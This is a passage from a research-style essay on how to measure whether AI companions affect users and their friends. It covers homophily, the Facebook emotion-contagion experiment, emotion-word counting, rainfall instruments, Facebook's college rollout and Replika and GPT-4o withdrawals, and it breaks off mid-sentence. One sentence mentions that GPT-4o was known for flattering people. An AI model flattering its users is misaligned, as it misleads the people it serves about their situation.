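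Defenders and critics of the contagion claims disagree less than their exchanges suggest. In *Here’s a useful response by Christakis to criticisms of the contagion-of-obesity claims*, Christakis accepts that observational methods still need assumptions and says he would love to see a better method. In his online notebook, *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks* (2025), Shalizi writes that he is convinced social influence happens, but that most studies of it provide "no information whatsoever".

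### Randomly assigned roommates

Universities that assign roommates at random remove homophily, because shy students are no more likely than others to get a shy roommate. But roommates still share surroundings that could affect them both, such as a noisy street or a broken heater. VanderWeele and An explain that researchers can avoid this problem by using something they measured before the students met. For example, Kremer and Levy found that students' drinking in the year before university predicted how much their randomly assigned roommates drank at university.

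Moods seem to spread much less. *Social Contagion of Mental Health* (Eisenberg, Golberstein and colleagues, 2013) used roommate assignments and found no significant overall contagion of mental health. For specific measures, the effects were small at most, with modest evidence for anxiety and depression and none for happiness. Hill and colleagues found almost the reverse among friends, where healthy mood appeared to spread and depression did not.

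Eisenberg and colleagues found that neither avoidance of unhappy roommates nor a general lack of contact explained the weak effects. They also found that roommates whose mental health was similar at the start grew closer. Homophily therefore reappeared within randomly assigned pairs, so studying only the roommates who became friends would have reintroduced the bias that random assignment removed.

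Another roommate study points to larger effects. WMRA's *Gloomy Thinking Can Be Contagious* (2013) reports that Gerald Haeffel and Jennifer Hames, at the University of Notre Dame, found that roommates strongly affected each other's mental health, for better and for worse. Gloomy habits of thought may spread more easily than moods. Even so, the roommate evidence as a whole gives little support to the large effects on happiness reported from Framingham.

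### When a lonely person's friend uses a chatbot

Similarity between friends could be mistaken for a spillover from companions. Folk and Dunn found that people who felt isolated tended to use chatbots socially more often later, and the roommate study suggests that people with similar mental health grow closer. So people whose friends use chatbots more should tend to be lonelier themselves, even if chatbots affect nobody.

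Suppose that 30% of shy pupils and 10% of the others in the imaginary school confide in a chatbot, with no effect on anyone. If Ben uses one, there is a 75% chance that he is shy and a 65% chance that Ana is, which makes her chance of being lonely 29.5%. If Ben doesn't use one, her chance is 23.9%. The gap of 5.6 percentage points is about 0.13 SD, larger than the 0.10 SD difference in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when they took AI away from the users themselves.

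A researcher might look only at pairs in which neither friend was lonely last year and Ana doesn't use a chatbot. Among these pairs, Ana's chance of being lonely is 23.1% if Ben uses one and 17.8% if he doesn't, so the gap barely changes. If a questionnaire correctly classified 80% of pupils as shy or not, comparing pairs in which Ana got the same result would remove only about a third of the original gap.

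The same bias could hide a real effect. If Ben's chatbot made him better company and lowered Ana's chance of being lonely by 5.6 points, the survey would show no difference. If instead mostly outgoing pupils who liked trying new things took up chatbots, their friends would tend to be outgoing too, and chatbots would appear to make users' friends less lonely. In the Yahoo study, early adopters were especially similar to each other, so the bias was largest soon after launch. Surveys from the first few years of AI companions could have the same problem.

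A large enough gap would still be informative. For shyness alone to produce a gap of 15 points in this school, it would have to be 50 points more common among pupils whose friend uses a chatbot than among the rest. The difference in the example is only 19 points, so a 15-point gap would be good reason to look for another cause. But studies have mostly found effects of around 0.1 SD or less on users themselves, so effects on their friends are unlikely to produce a gap too large for shyness to explain.

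Researchers could run a rough check using friends people lost touch with years ago. If a former friend's chatbot use predicts Ana's loneliness as well as her current friend Ben's does, similarity is more likely than influence to explain the link. Researchers would have to find those former friends and assume that Ana's old friendships reflected the same similarities as her current ones.

Randomly assigning roommates would solve only part of the problem. Suppose researchers asked students about their chatbot use before they arrived, and found that those assigned a roommate who used one became lonelier. The students' own shyness couldn't explain the result, because they didn't choose their roommates. But the roommates who used chatbots might be shyer, and a shy roommate may be less company with or without a chatbot. To separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the kind of person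 who uses one, researchers need something that changes roommates' chatbot use regardless of what they are like, such as an instrumental variable or random assignment of chatbot access.

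## The Facebook experiment and what emotion words measure

In January 2012 Facebook hid some emotional posts by friends from the feeds of nearly 700,000 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words in their own posts, by about one word in a thousand. Facebook assigned the filters at random, so similarity between friends can't explain the difference. But the researchers counted words and didn't ask anyone how they felt, and later studies have found that the emotion words people post are a poor guide to their mood.

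### What Facebook did

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two experiments that ran at the same time, from 11 to 18 January 2012, on 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. One experiment reduced the number of positive posts in the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts that people see when they open the site. The other reduced the number of negative posts. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. By this rule, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative.

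Each time someone in a filtered group loaded their feed, every post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted, depending on the person's user ID. An omitted post could still appear the next time they loaded the feed, or on the friend's own page, and the filter did not affect private messages.

Each experiment had its own control group, whose members had a similar share of posts hidden from their feeds at random. A single control group could not have matched both experiments, because hiding 10% of positive posts removes about 4.7% of a typical feed, while hiding 10% of negative posts removes only 2.2%. Facebook treated its general data policy as consent, and Verma later raised concerns about this on behalf of the journal in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*.

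The outcomes were the percentages of positive and negative words in each person's own status updates that week. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once. Together they wrote 122 million words, or roughly 200 each.

### One word in a thousand

The table shows how each filtered group differed from its control group.

| Posts that Facebook reduced | Positive words per 1,000 | Negative words per 1,000 |
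|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | −1.0 (0.02 SD) | +0.4 (0.01 SD) |
| Negative posts | +0.6 (0.008 SD) | −0.7 (0.02 SD) |

A person who writes 200 words a week would write one fewer positive word every five weeks if their feed had fewer positive posts. The filters also made people write less. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their controls, or six or seven words over the week, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer.

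Some of the published statistics are inconsistent. An effect's size in SD can be calculated from its t statistic and the number of people. For the rise in negative words, the t of 2.71 implies 0.01 SD, but the paper gives 0.001, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. For the rise in positive words, the t of 2.19 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, but the paper gives "P < 0.003". The 3.3% drop in words written also has a smaller test statistic than the 0.3% drop (4.78 against 7.22), although the groups were about the same size.

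The two main results are internally consistent and very unlikely to be due to chance. The confidence interval for the fall in positive words runs from about 0.013 to 0.027 SD. The rise in positive words is much less certain, since a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence when researchers have run four tests.

### Copying, tact and changed feelings

Kramer and colleagues concluded from counts of emotion words that "emotions expressed by others on Facebook influence our own emotions", and that this happens without people's awareness. But they did not measure emotions or awareness, and several other explanations fit the same counts.

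The psychologist Tal Yarkoni's *In defense of Facebook* (2014) gives the example of someone who logs on to post about a wonderful day at the beach and sees that an acquaintance's father has just died. The person may hold back out of tact, without feeling any sadder. People may also match their friends' topics. A filter that hides positive posts will hide many birthday greetings, and someone who doesn't see that it is a friend's birthday won't write "happy birthday".

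The word counts don't show whether people's feelings moved in the same direction as their friends' posts. Suppose Ana sees her friends' holiday photos, feels that her own life is dull by comparison, and posts a cheerful picture to keep up. She would use more positive words even though she felt worse. Kramer and colleagues presented their results as evidence against the worry that friends' good news makes people miserable, but Galen Panger, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, argued that the experiment's design can't settle that question.

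Kramer and colleagues had two arguments against simple copying. One was that hiding negative posts led people to write more positive words, and people can't copy words from posts that were already there in the same number. Panger points out that hiding one kind of post raises the proportion of the other. If Facebook hides half of the positive posts, the negative share of the feed rises from 22% to 29%, assuming that no post is both positive and negative. People who copied the general tone of their feed would then write more negative words. (Some posts were in fact both, but Kramer told Panger that he didn't know how many.)

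The other argument was that bad news usually affects people more than good news, so if people were reacting to their friends' news and not to their friends' emotions, hiding negative posts should have had a larger effect than hiding positive ones. The two effects were about equal. This may count against people reacting to the events themselves, but it doesn't rule out tact or topic-matching, which needn't be any stronger for bad news than for good.

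Differences in who posted may also have biased the results. The analysis left out about 68,000 people, presumably because they wrote no status updates that week. Since the filters made people write less, they may also have led some to write nothing. If 1% of a group fell silent for this reason, and they would have scored 2 SD above average on positive words, their absence would lower the group's average by 0.02 SD. Someone could easily score that high if their only post was "happy birthday Tom", which has a very high share of positive words.

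### A filtered feed in an unfiltered network

Facebook randomised individuals within one connected network, so some people in the control groups had friends in the filtered groups. If those friends posted fewer positive words, the controls would have seen fewer too, making the measured difference between the groups too small.

This interference was probably negligible. Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users Faces Blowback* reports that Facebook had 1.3 billion users, so the experiment included about one in 1,900 of them. At that rate, a control user with 200 friends had about a 5% chance of having at least one friend in a filtered group, and that friend's posts would have changed by about one word in a thousand. The true chance was somewhat higher because all the participants used Facebook in English.

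However, an experiment on so few users can't show what happens when a whole population's feeds change. It estimated how people respond when Facebook filters their own feed and leaves everyone else's alone. Kramer and colleagues wrote that their results supported the claim that emotions spread "through a network", but that would require at least one more step, from the people with filtered feeds to their friends, and nobody measured those friends.

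A rough calculation suggests that the effect on participants' friends would have been tiny. Hiding half of the positive posts lowers their share of a feed from 47% to about 31%, a fall of a third. People whose feeds were filtered this way used 2% to 3% fewer positive words. Someone whose friends all had filtered feeds, and who responded to their posts in the same proportion, would use about 0.2% fewer positive words. The experiment lasted only a week, and a filter that ran for a year might have larger effects.

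### Do tiny effects matter at scale?

Kramer and colleagues accept that the effects were small but argue that they still matter. They say the filter was a weak intervention, and that people's daily lives affect what they write far more than a few missing posts do. They also calculate that, because of Facebook's size, even an effect of 0.001 SD would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013, and they say emotions are related to physical health.

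The point about the weak intervention is fair, although the researchers could have tested it better. They varied the filter's strength from 10% to 90% but reported no estimate of how the effect changed with it. If people with the strongest filters had responded several times as much as those with the weakest, there would be a much stronger case that a larger change would have a larger effect.

The argument from scale is less convincing. Yarkoni compares an effect of 0.02 SD to making American men a twentieth of an inch taller. The Pew Research Center summed up the study's findings as "not much, actually" and warned that very large samples can make trivial differences statistically significant. With 155,000 people in each group, any effect above about 0.007 SD is statistically significant by the usual standard.

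The argument from scale assumes that the missing words reflect lost wellbeing. If people left those words out to be tactful, the total across a billion users would measure tact, not wellbeing. Multiplying the difference by the number of Facebook users also doesn't remove bias, so if the difference comes from who stopped posting, the resulting large number doesn't measure emotion.

### Twitter without manipulation

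Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, looked for the same effect without changing what anyone saw. They took a random sample of 3,800 Twitter users and collected their tweets from the last week of September 2014. For each tweet, they also collected everything posted in the previous hour by the accounts its author followed. They kept a tweet only if those accounts had posted at least 20 times in that hour, then used a program called SentiStrength to score all the tweets as positive, neutral or negative.

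To get a baseline, Ferrara and Yang pooled the earlier tweets for all users and drew from the pool at random. In this baseline, 17.3% of tweets were negative and 34.4% were positive. In the hour before people posted a negative tweet, 21.6% of the tweets available to them were negative, and in the hour before they posted a positive one, 38.9% were positive. Each figure is a little over four percentage points above the baseline.

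This comparison can't separate contagion from homophily. Because the researchers mixed all users' tweets together, their baseline is the average for the whole sample, not what each person usually sees. A gloomy user who follows gloomy accounts tends to have more negative tweets than average in their feed in the hour before posting a negative one, even if nobody influences anybody. Comparing each tweet with other hours in the same person's feed would remove lasting differences between users. It wouldn't remove the effect of shared events, such as a football result that upsets a user and the people they follow at the same time.

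Ferrara and Yang acknowledge that homophily could affect their results, that their software misses sarcasm, and that people may not have read every tweet in their feeds. They did not manipulate the feeds because they hoped to avoid the ethical problems of doing so. But their study also had no outside influence on the emotions in those feeds, such as the rainfall in another study that Kramer worked on.

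The Facebook results suggest that most of the Twitter pattern isn't contagion. Ferrara and Yang scored the balance of emotion from −1, when all emotional tweets are negative, to +1, when all are positive. When the tweets people could see scored 1 point higher, their own tweets scored about 0.7 higher on average. If this relationship were causal and held on Facebook, hiding half of the positive posts should have lowered the balance of people's own posts by about 0.2. In the experiment, the balance of positive and negative words moved by about 0.02. The comparison is rough because the sites and measures differ, but a tenfold gap is about what one would expect if people on Twitter mostly resembled those they followed or reacted to the same events.

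### How a computer counts emotions

Facebook measured emotion with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which compares each word in a text with word lists for different categories. If a person writes 200 words and ten of them are on the positive list, the positive score is 5%. The method is fast and open to inspection, and no researcher had to read anyone's posts.

LIWC counts words without considering context, so it finds a positive word in "I'm not happy" and in the sarcastic "great, another Monday". It also counts "She looks happy", which describes someone other than the writer. It gives "annoyed" the same weight as "furious". *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors* compares LIWC with people who coded the same text by hand. The 2007 version, which the Facebook experiment used, marked 4.1% of words as positive emotion, while the human coders marked 0.9%.

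Random assignment solves part of this problem. If LIWC misreads sarcasm equally often in both groups, the errors make a real effect harder to detect but don't create a false one. But a more accurate count would still record only what people chose to post, and they post with an audience in mind.

*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared more than a billion tweets with 1.73 million survey responses from across the United States. Among 1,208 counties, those whose residents used more of LIWC's positive words tended to have lower, not higher, life satisfaction (a correlation of −0.21). The words "lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive words used and were more common in poorer and less happy counties. Removing those three changed the correlation with happiness from −0.13 to +0.13. Negative words were more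 common in unhappier counties, as expected.

### Comparing words with feelings

The more direct test is to compare what people write with how they say they feel. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) did this in four studies of young adults, who reported their feelings throughout the day. The emotion words in their Facebook posts did not predict their reported feelings, or vice versa.

Other studies have found weak links. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) reports correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 among 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users. Jaidka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.04 between LIWC's positive words and wellbeing among 2,321 Facebook users.

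Counting emotion words in speech gives no better results. For *The Language of Well-Being*, 185 people wore audio recorders and reported their emotions four times a day. The Psychologist reports that, across 1,579 comparisons, the number of emotion words people spoke was not associated with their mood.

Kramer and colleagues cited earlier research in which LIWC scores correlated with wellbeing. Panger notes that one such study, by Kramer himself, used an average of 244 status updates per person, while people in the experiment wrote about five each. Averaging across 155,000 people would make up for so little text if the errors were only random. But when Kross and colleagues simulated much larger samples, statistically significant links between words and feelings appeared, and in three of their six models the link ran in the opposite direction to what theory predicts.

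How closely word counts match people's own ratings of their emotions seems to depend a great deal on the setting. Munin, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, applied several word-counting tools to three sets of data. When people described the best and worst events of their lives on camera, the tools' scores correlated with the speakers' own ratings at 0.51 to 0.64. In written accounts of rejecting someone, most correlations were below 0.2. In half-hour conversations between strangers, no link held up in both samples. The researchers suggest that people may be bad at summing up half an hour of feelings, so inaccurate self-ratings may be part of the reason.

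The weak correlation between emotion words and mood also undermines the claim that the Facebook effect was trivial. If the filter changed people's words only by changing their mood, and the correlation is 0.1 to 0.2, a change of 0.02 SD in words would imply a change of 0.1 to 0.2 SD in mood. That is at least as large as the fall in loneliness when people gave up AI for two weeks. If people were instead being tactful or matching topics, their mood may not have changed at all, so the experiment is compatible with both no effect on mood and one large enough to matter.

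Counting words is also an inefficient way to measure mood in a new study. A trial that asks people to report their mood needs about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 SD. A trial that counts words instead needs about 70,000 per group if the word counts have a correlation of 0.15 with self-reported mood.

### Language models as readers

Kross and colleagues found that human judges who read the Facebook posts could predict how the writers felt, which suggests the posts contained information that word counts missed. Language models can also take context into account, and could do so for millions of posts.

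Recent models' emotion ratings match those of human readers fairly well. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* compared emotion scores from Gemini 3.5 Flash and human raters on 450 utterances from therapy sessions, and found an average agreement of 0.74, where 1 is perfect. But the raters were also observers, so they and the model could agree and both be wrong about what the client felt.

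For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their own posts expressed, or marked it as neutral. On average across the categories, five language models identified half of the writers' labels, and 38% of the labels the models assigned matched the writers'. Human readers of the same age group, sex and race as the writer assigned matching labels at the same rate but identified only 29% of the writers' labels.

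These models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may well do better. The task was hard because many of the 27 emotions are similar. In one respect, though, it was easier than measuring wellbeing, because the writers marked what each post expressed, which may differ from how they felt.

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested whether models trained on observers' labels could predict speakers' own reports of their emotions. The models predicted how pleasant the speakers' feelings were moderately well, with an agreement of about 0.3, but could not predict how calm or excited they were. When speakers talked about something personally important, agreement on pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. This is encouraging for research on AI companions, because people often talk to them about personal matters.

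Switching from word lists to language models can also change a study's findings. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* compares the two methods on people's writing about daily stress. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.63 for positive emotion, 0.38 for negative emotion and only 0.08 for anxiety. On the same text, one method might show a rise in anxiety where the other shows no change.

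### What chat logs leave out

Companies that run AI companions could try to track users' wellbeing from the enormous number of private conversations they store. These conversations are an even less representative sample of people's feelings than Facebook posts, because users decide when to talk to a chatbot, often according to their mood. But they avoid one problem with Facebook posts, since users aren't performing for their friends.

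Suppose Ben has ten bad days and twenty good ones in a month. At first he talks to his companion on eight of the bad days and two of the good ones, so 80% of his conversations take place on bad days. Then he comes to enjoy the app and uses it on ten good days and the same eight bad ones. The bad-day share falls to 44%, and his logs become much more cheerful, though his mood hasn't changed. If he instead stopped confiding in the app and phoned Ana on his bad days, the logs would look even more cheerful.

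Users' emotion words may also reflect the chatbot's tone. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, people chatted with one version of GPT-4 that imitated an anxious person and another that did not. The emotional tone of people's messages was associated with the tone of the chatbot's. If an update made a companion more cheerful, users might write more cheerfully without feeling better. Much companion chat is also role-play, so a user who writes as a grieving widow may be enjoying the story.

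Even with a perfect reading of each message, an average across messages would give heavy users too much weight. Someone who sends 500 messages a day would count as much as 100 people who send five each. Researchers who used tweets to measure the wellbeing of populations faced a similar problem, and began to combine each person's tweets before averaging across people (World Happiness Report, 2023).

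None of these corrections would help measure spillovers, because people who don't use companions have no chat logs. If Ben's chatbot makes Ana lonelier, the only trace in his logs might be that he mentions her less.

Chat logs are better for measuring what people are exposed to. They can show how many hours Ben spends with his companion, whether it takes his side in quarrels, and whether it encourages him to call Ana. Researchers could compare those records with what Ben and Ana each say about their own lives when asked.

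## Natural experiments: weather, staggered launches and withdrawn products

A natural experiment is an outside event that changes people's behavior for reasons unrelated to their traits, so it can stand in for random assignment. Rain, for example, falls on cheerful and gloomy people alike, and Facebook reached some American colleges more than a year before others. The study of Facebook's college launch is the best model for research on AI companions because it measured the effect on whole student bodies, including students who never joined. When companies have changed or withdrawn AI companions, researchers have mostly counted distressed posts on Reddit, which leaves out users' friends.

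### Rain in one city, posts in another

An instrumental variable is an outside factor that changes the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through it. *Exercise contagion in a global social network* (Aral and Nicolaides, 2017) gives the example of the American draft lottery. Men who expected low wages were more likely to volunteer for the army, so veterans might have earned less than other men even if service had no effect on their wages. But lottery numbers were random, and some made men more likely to serve. If the men with those numbers later earned less on average, military service was the likely reason.

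Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used rain in the same way. They analysed what English-speaking Facebook users in the 100 largest American cities posted on 1,180 days between 2009 and 2012. They identified posts with positive or negative words using the same word-counting program as the Facebook experiment.

Suppose people in Seattle write 1,000 negative posts on a dry day and 1,012 on a wet one. Their friends in Phoenix, where it is dry on both days, write 15 more negative posts when it rains in Seattle. Dividing 15 by 12 gives 1.25 extra negative posts in Phoenix for each extra one in Seattle. Similarity between friends can't explain this, because the comparison is between the same people on wet and dry days.

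The real analysis did this for all 100 cities at once, adjusting for lasting differences between cities and for anything that affected the whole country on a given day, such as a holiday. A rainy day reduced positive posts by 1.19% and increased negative posts by 1.16%. Each extra positive post led friends to write 1.75 more positive posts (interval 1.51 to 1.99), and each extra negative post led them to write 1.29 more negative ones (interval 1.19 to 1.38). Coviello and colleagues conclude that for every person rain affects directly, it affects one to two others indirectly, through friendships.

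They also estimate that a rainy day in New York produces about 1,500 more negative posts by New Yorkers and 700 more by their friends in other cities. The second figure leaves out friends within New York, because the method can't measure contagion between people who have the same weather.

### Other ways for rain to reach a friend

These estimates are right only if rain in Seattle affects people in Phoenix through their friends' posts and in no other way. Statisticians call this the exclusion restriction. It would fail if Ben, stuck indoors in Seattle, phoned Ana in Phoenix to complain, or if a storm cancelled his flight to see her. It would also fail if a city without rain tended to be cloudy when it was raining in nearby cities.

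The weather where friends live might also affect a person's mood through exercise. Aral and Nicolaides studied 1.1 million runners who shared their runs online, and used the weather where friends lived as an instrument for how far those friends ran. An extra kilometre by friends led a runner to go about 0.3 kilometres further on the same day. Rain in Seattle might therefore keep Ben from running, which would lead Ana to run less and put her in a worse mood. She would then post more gloomily even if she never saw his posts.

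In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon turns this into a general method. If researchers have used the weather as an instrument for many different causes, each of those causes is another route by which weather could affect the outcome in the other studies. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and lists 194 potential violations, up from 137 in the earlier version that *Piranhas in the rain* (2020) discusses. Not all of them apply to Facebook posts, but even a small effect through another route matters here because rain changes posts so little. If other routes reduced positive posts in dry cities by 0.6%, they would add about 0.5 to the estimate of 1.75.

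Coviello and colleagues included only days when the focal city was dry, but got similar results using only wet days. Adjusting for how often people wrote about the weather made little difference. They also tested whether tomorrow's rain appeared to affect friends' posts today, which is impossible, and found no significant effect.

This last check is valuable because regional trends can make rain appear to affect something it doesn't. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) shows that this happens because nearby places tend to have similar rainfall. In simulations, standard tests found such false effects in up to 99% of cases. But tomorrow's rain can reveal only problems that last from one day to the next, not the same-day effect of a phone call or a cancelled flight.

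The size of the estimates is a better reason for doubt. If it rained on all of Ana's friends but not on her, their positive posts would fall by 1.19% and hers by 1.75 times as much, or 2.1%, which is more than if it had rained only on her. Unless the estimate already includes some of the later rounds of influence, the effect would also grow as it spread, with one extra positive post leading to 1.75 among friends, 3.1 among their friends and 5.4 at the next step.

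The Facebook experiment found much weaker influence than the rainfall study. Its filters reduced people's own positive words by 2% to 3%, whereas the rainfall estimate of 1.75, taken at face value, implies a fall of more than half. Distant friends may well influence what people post, but that estimate is very likely too high, and even an accurate one would describe posts, which are a poor guide to how people felt.

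The running study is more believable because devices recorded the distances, so nobody had to infer behaviour from words, and because an influence of 0.3 shrinks as it passes from person to person. A regression that ignored the weather overstated friends' influence by 72% to 81%, which shows how much an instrument can change the estimate.

Friends in neighbouring cities can also meet. Vachuska (2022), in *Inter-City Emotional Synchrony Is Conditional on Mobility Patterns*, compared tweets from seven adjoining cities in Virginia with mobile-phone records of where people went. Positive emotion in one city predicted positive emotion in another only when their residents had enough contact. Vachuska warns against reading this as contagion, since people who visit the same places share the same surroundings.

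Rain would be a poor instrument for studying AI companions because a wet evening might both lead Ben to spend longer with his chatbot and stop him from meeting Ana. Researchers need an event that changes his access to the chatbot and little else.

### Facebook arrives, one college at a time

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted colleges in stages, and students could join only with an email address from an admitted college. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, collected the arrival dates for 775 colleges, many of them from archived copies of Facebook's front page. They linked these dates to a national survey of students' health that ran twice a year from 2000 to 2008.

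They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change over the same period. Suppose the average score for poor mental health rises from 50 to 54 at colleges that get Facebook between two surveys, and from 48 to 51 at colleges that don't. The first group's score rises by four points and the second's by three, so the estimated effect of Facebook is one point. The subtraction removes any lasting difference between the colleges, as well as anything that affected students everywhere, such as a recession.

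The method requires parallel trends, meaning that without Facebook the average scores in both groups would have changed by the same amount. In the example, the first group's score would have risen from 50 to 53. The two groups can still differ at the start. The colleges that got Facebook first were more selective, and their students already had worse mental health.

With many colleges and surveys, researchers estimate the effect with a regression:

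Poor mental health = college's usual level + national level at that survey + β × (1 if Facebook has arrived, 0 if not) + student characteristics + error

Braghieri and colleagues estimated β at 0.085 SD (interval roughly 0.02 to 0.15) from about 360,000 responses. They calculated that this corresponds to a rise from 25% to 27% in the share of students with depression on the PHQ-9.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without Facebook, but researchers can check whether mental health at the different groups of colleges was already diverging. They found no sign of this in the terms before Facebook arrived. When they allowed each group its own steady trend, the estimate fell only to 0.077 SD. They also compared students at the same college in the same survey who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, and found worse effects with longer exposure.

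The colleges got Facebook at different times, which creates a more technical problem. An ordinary regression partly compares colleges that have just received Facebook with colleges that have had it for a year. If the harm is still growing in the second group, the regression underestimates the harm in the first. Braghieri and colleagues used four newer methods that avoid these comparisons, and all of them showed effects that increased over time.

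### Counting the students who never joined

The survey didn't ask students whether they used Facebook, so the 0.085 SD is an average over everyone at a college, including those who never joined. It therefore estimates the total effect on the community.

About 85% of students at colleges with access had a Facebook profile by September 2005. Average mental health would worsen by 0.085 SD if users worsened by 0.10 SD and non-users didn't change, or if everyone worsened by 0.085 SD, and the study can't separate these possibilities. Non-users are unlikely to have suffered most of the harm, because they would have had to worsen by 0.57 SD to produce the whole effect on their own.

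The result shouldn't be applied directly to today's social media, let alone to companions. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the early site had no content feed and no general photo sharing. Braghieri and colleagues think the harm came mainly from students comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers. A private conversation with a chatbot gives Ana much less to compare herself with.

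AI companions didn't launch one college at a time. Before counting spillovers, an effect of 0.10 SD on each user would change a community's average by 0.085 SD if 85% of people used companions, but by only 0.01 SD if 10% did. A study of companions would therefore need a much larger survey, or a community in which far more people use them.

### Companions that changed or disappeared

Companies have also created natural experiments by changing or withdrawing companions. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content on the app. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. On 24 March it offered the feature again to people who had signed up before February.

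In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts. Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had classified as sad and found that 60 linked the sadness to changes in the writer's Replika.

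The share of negative posts rose by 12 percentage points more than it did in the same weeks of 2022, and by 15 points more than it did around another Replika update in June 2023. The time of year or a general dislike of updates is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

But the total number of posts also quadrupled, from 93 to 374 a day, and upset users may have posted more than contented ones. De Freitas and colleagues accept that this part of their work can't establish causation. The Italian order covered only Italy, but the company removed the feature worldwide, so no group of Replika users kept the old version for comparison.

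OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model known for flattering people, from ChatGPT in August 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the company restored it for paying subscribers after strong complaints. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it would retire it from ChatGPT on 13 February. A survey of 100,000 ChatGPT users would include about 100 people who used the model on any given day, far too few to change the average noticeably.

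Character.AI's restrictions on minors affected a more clearly defined group. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat by late November, and it limited them to two hours a day in the meantime. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes companion app users who reported grief comparable to losing a person when companies changed or shut down their companions.

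In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far. They found 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, half of them for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 of the 30, they collected 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after it. They adjusted for changes over the same period on forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

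After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds for stress rose by 6%. Stress then declined slowly. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 12%, though the interval includes zero. The immediate rise in suicidal expression and loneliness was larger when a change removed something users relied on for the relationship. The rise in loneliness was also larger when the company gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations.

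Some of this result could come from how Do and colleagues chose the events. They counted a change as a disruption only if users had lost access to a companion completely or there was evidence that users had reacted badly. The average therefore leaves out lesser changes that users accepted calmly. The software that classified the posts may also have classified discussion of the event as distress, since people on these forums often describe a companion as having died.

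### What a sudden loss measures

Even a perfect measure of users' distress at losing a companion wouldn't show whether companions are good or bad for them. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various losses, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 75 for a pet, 64 for Replika and lower for every other product. People are often miserable for months after losing a dog, but that doesn't mean dogs are bad for their owners. Grief doesn't prove a benefit either, since someone can grieve for a partner who made them unhappy.

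Losing a companion therefore does not simply reverse the effect of having one. Two weeks after a shutdown, a user may be grieving, missing a daily habit or lonely because the chatbot had replaced friends. Six months later, the grief may have faded and the user may be seeing friends again. The data from Do and colleagues end after 14 days, when grief and anger probably have the largest effect.

Users can also switch products. Do and colleagues describe an earlier study of 58 users of the companion app Soulmate, many of whom tried to recreate their companion elsewhere after the app closed. GPT-4o remained available to software developers through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so a determined user could still reach it. If a user moves from one app to another within a day, their wellbeing may not change, but that wouldn't mean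 companions have no effect on them.

Outages cause less switching because people expect the service to return. They usually come without warning, which makes them a little like a random experiment. An outage at eight in the evening in London happens at four in the morning in Tokyo, so researchers could compare people who lost their evening chat with people who were asleep. Ideally, both groups would already be reporting their mood several times a day. Such a study could measure the effect of missing one conversation, but not of a year without a companion. An outage of ChatGPT would also disrupt people's work and homework.

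None of the forum studies can measure spillovers. If Ben spends a month mourning his Replika, Ana might see more of him, or she might have to listen to him every night. Neither effect would appear on a Replika forum unless she posted about it there. To measure the effect on her, researchers need a survey that would have included her anyway.

### A study that could include everyone

The most promising events are restrictions that begin in some places before others, or that apply only to people below a certain age. For example, by January 2026 OpenAI had introduced software in "most markets" that estimates whether a user is under 18, which implies that some markets didn't yet have it. The companion app Chai blocked free use in particular countries, according to Do and colleagues. Researchers could link the dates of such changes to health or school surveys that were already running, as Braghieri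 and colleagues did.

Suppose that 10 of a country's 30 regions bar under-18s from open-ended chat with companions from September. All 30 regions already survey their secondary schools every spring and autumn, asking about loneliness, life satisfaction and chatbot use. The main regression would be:

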